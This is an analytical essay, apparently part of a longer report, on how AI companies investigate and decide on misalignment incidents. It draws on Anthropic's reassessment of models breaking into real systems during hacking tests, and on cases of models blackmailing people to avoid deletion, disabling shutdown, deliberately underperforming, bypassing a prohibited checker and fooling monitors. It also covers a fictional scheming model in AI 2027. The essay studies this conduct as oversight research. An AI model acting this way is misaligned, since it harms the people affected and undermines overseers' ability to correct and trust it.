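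By 31 August, Anthropic was less sure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment problems as preliminary findings: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a long reassessment that confirmed both, renaming them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic now called the models' actions misaligned and conceded that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

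### What the later tests found

Most of the tests concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic first checked whether the model could have recognized the real internet. It showed each output the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies classified 79 percent of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

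This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and anyone given such an instruction by a trusted source should need more evidence before rejecting it. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether the output was real, but nobody asked the model that during the incident.

A second test avoided both problems. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, edited the preceding output to look more like the real internet, and let the model continue many times. If it had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have made it stop more often. The edits raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead with actions outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time with or without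 them.

When Anthropic added a line saying explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the false belief did affect the model's behavior, but the model stopped acting on it only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That fell to about 15 percent by its 250th action and close to zero when it published the package more than a thousand actions later, even though the evidence that the internet was real grew over the same period. Weick described a similar pattern in people who have committed themselves to an action, although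 the model's pattern may have a different cause.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time under ordinary questioning and 27 percent when promised that its answer was private. Anthropic noted that this effect was not large, but it is a good reason not to treat the model's statements as plain reports of its beliefs. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence of the same problem. In 44 of 234 places where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into text indicated that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic did not regard this result as decisive.

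The research model's good behavior turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. In July, Anthropic had cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still listed the fact that this model stopped among its reasons for optimism.

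Later investigation supported part of the July explanation for two of the models. Opus 4.7 seemed to assume that the organizers had arranged for the real company to take part. More evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior. But a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and an explicit note in its instructions reduced it to zero. The research model always gave up within a few steps of losing its target if its instructions let it abandon an impossible task without penalty. A better-designed test would therefore have prevented much of the harm, as Anthropic had written in July. But Opus 4.7 almost never considered on its own whether it had permission, which would remain a problem in a well-designed test.

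These results all come from Anthropic, which relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to the records and employees.

### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search could not find runs that Anthropic had wrongly excluded. In August, while collecting records for METR, employees found more runs that had also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine.

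Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Claude may not be a suitable judge of Claude. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The wider search did find the incident again, however, so the same reasoning did not mislead it in that case.

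Anthropic defended its July account by saying it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It identified all three on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July, and published three days later. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they needed to hear about them soon, and the later tests took weeks. This was a good reason to publish the facts in July, but not a diagnosis, which the affected organizations didn't need to secure their systems. Anthropic could have written that it did not yet know why the models had acted as they did.

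The July diagnosis also suited Anthropic, which presented it as one of several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. But the company had stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, said that the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp, and published the evidence against its explanation within six weeks. It announced a harmless explanation early but kept looking for others, so this was not a full case of early closure.

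While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. One was trained on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other was not, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that dropping those tasks was a mistake and that this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. It had given employees' good impression more weight than the test results, the reverse of OpenAI's decision to trust good numbers over an impression. In both cases, the warning was weak and the favorable evidence was that people liked the model.

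Anthropic also made smaller misjudgments of this kind. It reported in August that its automated monitors had flagged training tasks that models could cheat on, but human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. The flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. In February, though, Anthropic took it seriously when Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company saw this as one of several signs that the model was learning to game its training, and discarded three days of work.

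### Ten alarming behaviors with harmless explanations

Many alarming cases turn out to be less serious on closer inspection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post, argues for model forensics, which means running experiments after an incident to find out why a model acted as it did. Its first example, much like the three short logs, is a model that deletes the code that monitors it, perhaps to escape oversight and perhaps only to save time. The post then lists ten real cases in which investigators found a harmless explanation.

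| Model | What it did | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Made up search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic | It took the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, which training had taught it to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models | Refused to help with some safety research | They may have suspected a trick to get around their safeguards |
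| Claude Mythos Preview | Used aggressive methods that the user would not have approved | It was overzealous about finishing the user's task |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmailed people who threatened to delete it | A line in its instructions pushed it toward drastic action |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Misbehaved in tests | It treated them as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Several models | Disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down | They were unsure whether the task or the shutdown came first |
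| Gemini models | Took the very action that a test was looking for | They recognized the test and acted out the misbehavior on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was broken, and its instructions did not cover that |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Copied answers to practice problems into a prompt it was supposed to improve | Poor judgment, since it stopped when it had to record whether it was doing this |
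| DeepSeek R1 | Did badly on a math test on purpose | It read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to score low |

The clearest numbers come from a test, studied by Hopman and colleagues, in which a model faces deletion and has the means to blackmail someone. One line of the instructions told the model to analyze its situation and what that meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 chose blackmail in 86 percent of runs with that line and 18 percent without it. If a drive to survive had been the main cause, removing one line should not have made so much difference. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' written reasoning had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail.

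But 18 percent is still almost one run in five, and the deleted line did not tell the model to blackmail anyone. The experiment is good evidence against a strong, general drive to survive. It would not reassure a company about to let the model manage its email, especially since a customer might innocently write a similar line.

The shutdown case shows how people can agree on the cause of a behavior and still disagree about whether it is harmless. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* tested whether models would act to prevent their own shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in this setting and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority.

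A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that this missed the point. People have long worried that capable AI systems will do things their developers don't want because those things help them achieve their goals. An agent that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish its math problems is an example, even if it has no interest in its own survival. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also suggests caution about extending the result to other models. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, clearer instructions affected how often the models resisted shutdown, as the Google DeepMind team would expect, but the models differed substantially.

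Mythos 5 also stopped when Anthropic told it plainly that it was on the real internet, but Anthropic still called its behavior misaligned because it had carried on despite strong evidence. So if a clear instruction stops a behavior, that doesn't by itself show that the cause was harmless. An investigator would also need to know how the model acts when instructions are slightly unclear, as they often are.

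Two entries in the table might fail the tests that Anthropic used in September. One is that Gemini 3.1 Pro treated tests as simulations, which is much like the explanation that Anthropic gave for Mythos 5 in July and later found inadequate. The other is that Mythos Preview was overzealous. The post lists this as a harmless explanation, but Anthropic's reassessment cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier and milder form of misalignment. Researchers can agree about what a model did, and roughly about why, but still disagree about whether it was misalignment.

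### Telling a mistake from misalignment

The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. This distinction is useful but leaves out some cases, such as Mythos 5's misleading reasoning. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that this reasoning was misleading, but also thought it had ignored what it could easily have known.

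To apply the definition, an investigator has to work out what each explanation implies and then check it. Anthropic, describing a system that automates this work, gives the example of a model that makes a coding error because misleading names in the code confuse it. If that explanation is right, changing the names should prevent the error. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the forensics post, uses the same logic on six test environments. It says investigators should first read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Investigators can't look up the true answer, so they rely on several independent experiments agreeing. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an earlier post on the subject, stresses that the aim is either to build a rigorous case against the model or to establish that the alarm was false.

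The forensics post examines one of the paper's cases, in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, was given a small programming task. It had to install a program that checks code for a certain type of error each time someone submits a change, and then submit its own change. But the code was already full of such errors, so the checker blocked the submission. The model could fix all the errors or bypass the checker, but its instructions prohibited bypassing it. It did so anyway in 13 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

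The investigators first asked whether the shortcut was deliberate. If the model was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the same situation as an outsider, but it never did. These results suggest something like laziness rather than confusion.

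The researchers then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. If so, it might try to hide what it had done. To test this, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model that was hiding the shortcut to choose the narrower review more often after taking it than after doing the job properly, but they saw no such pattern.

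The post calls this an absence of evidence and warns that the investigators "could easily be wrong". The model may have recognized the test, or it may not have understood that a narrow review would protect it. Or it may have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover anything up.

A negative result like this can change the investigators' estimate only a little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the model knows it is going against the user's wishes. The review test has a 40 percent chance of exposing this knowledge if the model has it, and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm if it does not. A positive result would raise their estimate from 20 to 83 percent, but a negative one would lower it only to 13 percent, which is still above the 10 percent threshold for halting an agent in the earlier example.

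The investigators could make a negative result more informative by first trying the test on a model they have trained to hide its shortcuts. If the test exposed such models 90 percent of the time, and worked as well on the model under investigation, a negative result would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 2.5 percent. Without such a check, the investigators may find no sign of bad intent only because the test was poor.

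"Laziness" may also not be a benign explanation. A model that avoids one tedious check, like an agent that turns off its log to save time, will probably avoid others, so fixing that one behavior is not enough.

### What the cases imply about the odds

According to the post, ten harmless explanations held up. Two others failed, OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026. This ten-out-of-twelve tally doesn't show how often harmless explanations are right, because the post's ten cases were collected to persuade readers that alarming behavior often has harmless causes. Someone with that aim could find ten examples whether 95 percent or only 20 percent of alarming cases were harmless, as long as there were enough cases to choose from. The post also claims more broadly that investigators of concerning behavior have largely found benign explanations, but it gives no count of the cases in which they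 did not.

Most of the ten also came from tests that researchers had designed to provoke bad behavior. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes this point about many of the most worrying examples in the field. Researchers still regularly run such tests, for example by giving a model a goal and then adding a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of this kind on models from six developers to look for misaligned behavior. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that many studies of misalignment read too much into what models do, because they use vague concepts and fragile datasets and do too little to test what causes the behavior. If that is right, some of the ten cases should never have caused much alarm, and their harmless explanations would be weak evidence about an anomaly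 that an engineer comes across in ordinary work.

The failures are a biased sample because nobody writes a postmortem about a harmless explanation that was correct. Perrow made a similar point about accidents. Suppose a company closes 1,000 anomalies as harmless and is wrong about 20 of them. In 10 of those 20, something breaks and the company investigates thoroughly. It also investigates 1 in 100 of the remaining cases, and the first explanation holds in about 10 of them. An outsider who counted only the investigations would think the company was wrong about half the time, when its actual error rate was 2 percent.

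But wrong explanations can also go uncounted. In the same example, most of the other ten wrong explanations remain recorded as correct. Anthropic might never have found its three incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own, and it found the fourth only because it was preparing for an outside investigation.

Anthropic's wider search comes closest to a full count. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but the four incidents involved only seven runs, so almost all the flags were false alarms for serious intrusions. This supports the view that most anomalies are harmless, at least when the warning sign is as weak as a web address in a transcript. It provides little evidence about stronger signs, such as an agent that turns off its own log. The search also looked for only one kind of trouble, and would not have counted a model that misbehaved without going online.

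The two lists are more useful for judging which harmless explanations to trust. The two explanations that failed rested on evidence that would have looked much the same if something had been wrong. A flattering model also gets good ratings, and a model that is rationalizing also writes that it is in a simulation. The more convincing explanations in the table rested on experiments in which investigators changed the supposed cause and the behavior changed with it. Even those explanations were often incomplete, as the remaining 18 percent of blackmail runs shows, but the experiments could have counted against them.

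A company could estimate its own error rate by picking closed cases at random and investigating each as thoroughly as Anthropic investigated Mythos 5. If it checked about 150 and every harmless explanation held up, it could be 95 percent confident that it had wrongly closed fewer than 2 percent of its cases, provided the investigations themselves were reliable. This would take people a great deal of work, but Anthropic's automated system has already run thousands of simpler investigations, looking for unexpected behavior in transcripts from any source and testing explanations by editing the prompts.

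## From first report to executive decision inside an AI company

By the time an executive hears about an anomaly, several people have already handled it, and each of them may have made the harmless explanation look a little stronger. No AI company has published a complete record of an anomaly, from the first alert to the final meeting. The following account of the three short logs is therefore partly conjecture, but companies have documented some of what they do at each of its five stages.

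### Noticing

The engineer found the short logs by luck, while clearing disk space. A large company would rely mostly on software. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flagged suspicious ones within 30 minutes. The system caught every incident that employees had reported and some that they had missed. It covered more than 99.9 percent of the agents' activity.

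Coverage was worse at OpenAI, which acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools. Gaps can also last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months.

If nobody notices an anomaly, the company carries on as though it had found a harmless explanation. Large numbers of alerts have a similar effect. A monitor that flags one run in a thousand produces 10,000 flags for every 10 million runs. In a post on OpenAI's safety measures, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who warned that people get tired of false or minor alerts and stop looking.

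It is conjecture that three short logs would get lost in this way, but a monitor that reads logs cannot examine the minutes they leave out. To keep considering the more worrying explanations, the company would need a separate program that checks whether each log is complete and treats any gap as an event in its own right.

### Labeling

The engineer now has to describe what she found. OpenAI's new monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Switching off a log would count as an attempt to defeat a safeguard if the company keeps logs to supervise its agents, but would look like routine maintenance if it keeps them only to help programmers find bugs. OpenAI gives an alert the highest priority only if the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, so the description also determines how quickly people respond.

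Those categories and priorities are documented, but how an engineer would choose between them is conjecture. "Bug" has several advantages: bugs are common, and a team already exists to fix them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that reasonable people start out skeptical of misalignment, and that sensational stories about AI have made true cases harder to believe. An engineer who writes "possible concealment" will therefore have to defend that label, which probably wouldn't be necessary with "bug".

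She could instead title the ticket "agent switched off logging in 3 runs, cause unknown". Under the title, she could list the four explanations, how likely she thinks each one is, and a test that would help tell them apart. The team could close the ticket only after running the test or writing down why it didn't run it.

### Fixing

The bug explanation gains most at this stage, because almost any repair will seem to confirm it. Suppose the team thinks a bug is ten times as likely as concealment, and ignores the other explanations. Blocking the command that switches off logging would end the short logs whatever their cause. After a clean month the odds would therefore still be ten to one, but the team would have no symptom left to investigate.

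Alternatively, the team could repair the suspect line in the script, leave the command available and add a second log that the agent cannot switch off. If the script caused the short logs, they should stop. If the agent was hiding something, they should continue at the old rate of about 3 in 4,000, with a 5 percent chance of a month without any. Such a month would raise the odds in favor of a bug from ten to one to about 200 to one.

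This calculation is optimistic, because three cases are too few to establish the old rate. If that rate was really 1 in 6,500, a clean month would happen by luck more than half the time, and the odds would rise, but to less than 20 to one. An agent that noticed the second log might also behave better because of it. Leaving the command available is also risky, so the team could block it in normal use and run the experiment on an isolated copy.

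The experiment also requires records that a quick repair may destroy. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigators need at least the full transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on. Even then, they may not be able to repeat a run in which the agent used a live outside service. Many repairs overwrite the only copy of these records, though OpenAI's responders kept a copy of the server they rebuilt in July.

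A company might also try to train the behavior away. When OpenAI announced its new monitors, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, asked what would happen to training runs the monitors flagged. If the company discarded those runs and continued training, he suggested, it would be selecting for models that were better at fooling the monitors. According to Mowshowitz, Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

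OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. The company paused employees' access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

### Summarizing for executives

An executive needs a short account, and doubts are the easiest part to leave out. Anthropic's conclusion about its models' break-ins seems to have become more certain in this way, though the readers were legislators rather than executives. The company's July account had called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who quotes a letter from the company to Congress describing the incidents as "best understood as a consequence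 of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. The letter may have contained qualifications that Calvin did not quote.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) preserves more of the reasoning. It divides the case that misalignment poses little risk into eight claims and has a section on limitations. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but the report calls each of them only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in its heading.

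This can be reasonable, because several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. If two independent checks each divide the odds of misalignment by three, together they divide them by nine. But if a model can recognize both checks as tests and behave well in them, the second adds very little. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. An executive who read only the main claim would not know how much it depends on models failing to recognize the tests.

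A summary of the logging case could keep the other explanations open in one sentence: "This is probably a bug (about 90 percent), but nobody has found the faulty line, and concealment would have looked the same so far." It could also include a paragraph by whoever disagrees most. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a larger scale when they published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which concluded that the risk was very low, together with an internal review and one by METR.

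### Deciding whether to halt

If the summary reads only "logging bug under repair", the executive has nothing to decide. If it includes the 10 percent, she has to weigh a possible danger against the certain cost of stopping. Believing the harmless explanation would save the company money, which gives her a new reason to favor it.

If the alert counted as severe, OpenAI's 30-minute rule would stop the job, because nobody could confirm in that time that the short logs were only a bug.

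The rule is documented, but there is no record of how it affects people's judgment. It could lead staff who want to keep a job running to spend the half hour it gives them looking for a harmless explanation. OpenAI could check for this by counting how many alerts people dismiss in the last few minutes and having someone else investigate a random sample of those alerts.

### Two forecasts of the decision

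*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines this decision at a company called OpenBrain. The company's best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. An older model discovers that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to Agent-4, as though it had been holding back. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity keep finding signs that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

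Each anomaly could have an ordinary explanation. The safety researchers collect the anomalies in a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 while they investigate. Executives are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. After someone leaks the memo, the researchers make their case to a committee of executives and government officials. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

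The people who want to stop have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did before the *Challenger* launch, so their opponents need only show that a harmless explanation is still possible. This differs from early closure, because the researchers have pooled the anomalies and the committee knows about the harmful explanation. The compromise might also make it harder to find out the truth, since more safety training could teach Agent-4 to set off fewer detectors.

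In one of the scenario's two endings, the company races ahead. In the other, it learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts. Neither ending is evidence of how a real committee would behave. Readers also know that Agent-4 is guilty, which makes the committee look more foolish than it would to someone who had only the memo.

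In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued more pessimistically that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He returned to the argument in Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, which is about models that secretly work against their developers. He wrote that a company might keep using such a model for a good reason, such as needing it to reduce a greater danger from other companies' AI, but might also do so without a good reason.

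Shlegeris proposed that a company that finds such evidence should, at a minimum, disclose it publicly and stop almost all use of that model and any other at least as capable. Under this standard, the company should resume use only if independent experts agree that doing so is the best way to reduce risk. He guessed that companies would not be that responsible.

The two forecasts describe different failures. Better evidence might have persuaded the committee in *AI 2027*, but the company in Shlegeris's argument already has good evidence. The problem he describes doesn't depend on misinterpretation, so none of the methods for keeping rival explanations under consideration would solve it.

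### Between doing nothing and halting

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* responds to the objection that developers won't withdraw a misaligned model by pointing out that they have many options between doing nothing and withdrawing it. A company can accept a slower or less useful agent in return for closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power than it would have approved before the incident. Even a company that cares only about speed has a reason to act, because a model that sabotages research will slow the company down.

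The earlier calculation for the logging case shows how much a middle option can matter. In that case, a needless halt did one unit of harm and a needed halt prevented nine. Suppose the company can also restrict the agent to jobs that a person reviews. A needless restriction does 0.1 units of harm, and a needed one prevents six. The table gives the average benefit of each choice compared with doing nothing.

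| Independent signals so far | Probability of danger | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 15.5% | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 36% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The company was right to carry on after one signal if its only other choice was to halt the agent. If it can also restrict the agent, it should do that after one signal, and halt it only when the probability of danger exceeds about 23 percent. A middle option with little downside therefore justifies acting sooner but waiting longer before a halt.

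This depends heavily on the restriction working. If it prevents only one unit of harm instead of six, halting becomes the better choice at about 10 percent, almost the same threshold as without a middle option. The committee in *AI 2027* faces this problem because its compromise relies on monitoring a model that is smarter than its monitors and already runs the company's cybersecurity. Before accepting such a compromise, executives should ask how much harm it would prevent if the worrying explanation were true.

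### What OpenAI did in August, September and October 2026

In a statement on 18 August, OpenAI said it had slowed down that month because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it planned to release, for two weeks. It put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It also estimated that monitoring an activity increased the computing it required by about 20 percent. Chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

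Joshua Saxe, the security executive who had criticized OpenAI to the New York Times, attributed the pause to self-interest, since no company wants to train models that hack their way out and create legal liability. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI more credit but noted that it still planned to release Astra as soon as possible. Whatever its motive, the pause contradicts the claim that a company would never slow down. But OpenAI paused after the break-in was already public, when it no longer had to decide whether an ambiguous signal was serious. The pause is therefore little evidence of what the company would have done with only the warnings from May and June.

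OpenAI's decision about a later model is a better test, because no accident is known to have preceded it. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

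OpenAI's decision counts against the most pessimistic forecasts, because the company gave up a planned release over test results without waiting to find out whether the deception would do any harm. But the tests had a standard for the model to fail, and an engineer who finds an unfamiliar anomaly has none. A company may also find it harder to stop using a model that its own research depends on than to give up a release.

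On 9 October, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not describe the violations in more detail.

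The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

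Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company whose systems have just been shown to be insecure has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, but it could also use them to silence critics. It would help to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect how people report anomalies. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who is unsure why the researchers were dismissed may think it safer to title a ticket "logging failure" than "possible concealment", particularly if an outside investigator might read it. There is no published evidence that this has happened.

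### An outsider's reading of a reassuring conclusion

In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment very low. It later concluded that the risk was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the later conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

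An executive who hears only that a model's risk is "low" cannot tell how long that conclusion will last, because that depends on why the risk is low. If the developer has trained the model well, the next one may be safe too, but if the model is safe only because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, the conclusion may not hold for the next release.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its arguments better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They saw examples that the public version left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

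METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Even an outsider with full access needs a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim like "the short logs will stop once we repair line 40 of the script" is far easier to test than "the agent is safe."

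### Honest misreading or deliberate risk

Suppose the agent was hiding something, and an investigator wants to know why the company let it run. Employees may have sincerely believed they were seeing a logging bug, or they may have recognized the danger and continued anyway. The final ticket would be labeled "known logging bug" in either case, so she would need the records of how employees chose that label.

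| Record | Suggests an honest misreading | Suggests a decision to proceed despite the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the ticket | The wording changes when new evidence arrives | Someone replaces "possible concealment" with "bug" without new evidence |
| Tests that people proposed | Nobody thought of the decisive test, or the team ran it and misread the result | A manager rejected the test because it might delay the release |
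| Drafts of the summary | The author never expressed any doubt | An early draft mentions doubts, and a later one omits them |
| Minutes of the decision | People discuss only whether the agent is dangerous | People weigh the danger against a deadline or a competitor |
| Precautions | The agent keeps its access to everything | Executives keep it away from their own files but leave it running elsewhere |

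None of these is conclusive alone. An editor may cut a doubt to save space, and a manager may sincerely think a test is a waste of time. The investigator could also ask whether people's estimates of the danger changed when only the consequences of stopping had changed. If an engineer put the chance of concealment at 20 percent on Monday and 2 percent on Wednesday, having learned only the release date in between, the date probably influenced her. She might not have realized it, which would put her somewhere between the two columns.

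Shlegeris pointed out that proceeding despite a danger is not always wrong. A company with good reasons for proceeding should be able to write them down at the time, along with its estimate of the danger, and show them to someone independent. The decision would be much harder to defend if the company told its executives there was a 10 percent chance of concealment but told its customers the agent had a logging bug.

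People who expect an investigator to read their messages may write less candidly, or phone instead. They have less control over automatic records, such as the time of each alert, who lowered its priority and how long they spent on it. These records are also cheap to store, but the company has to keep them long enough. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and employees did not find it until August. If the company had deleted its records after 90 days, employees would have had no record of the incident to find.
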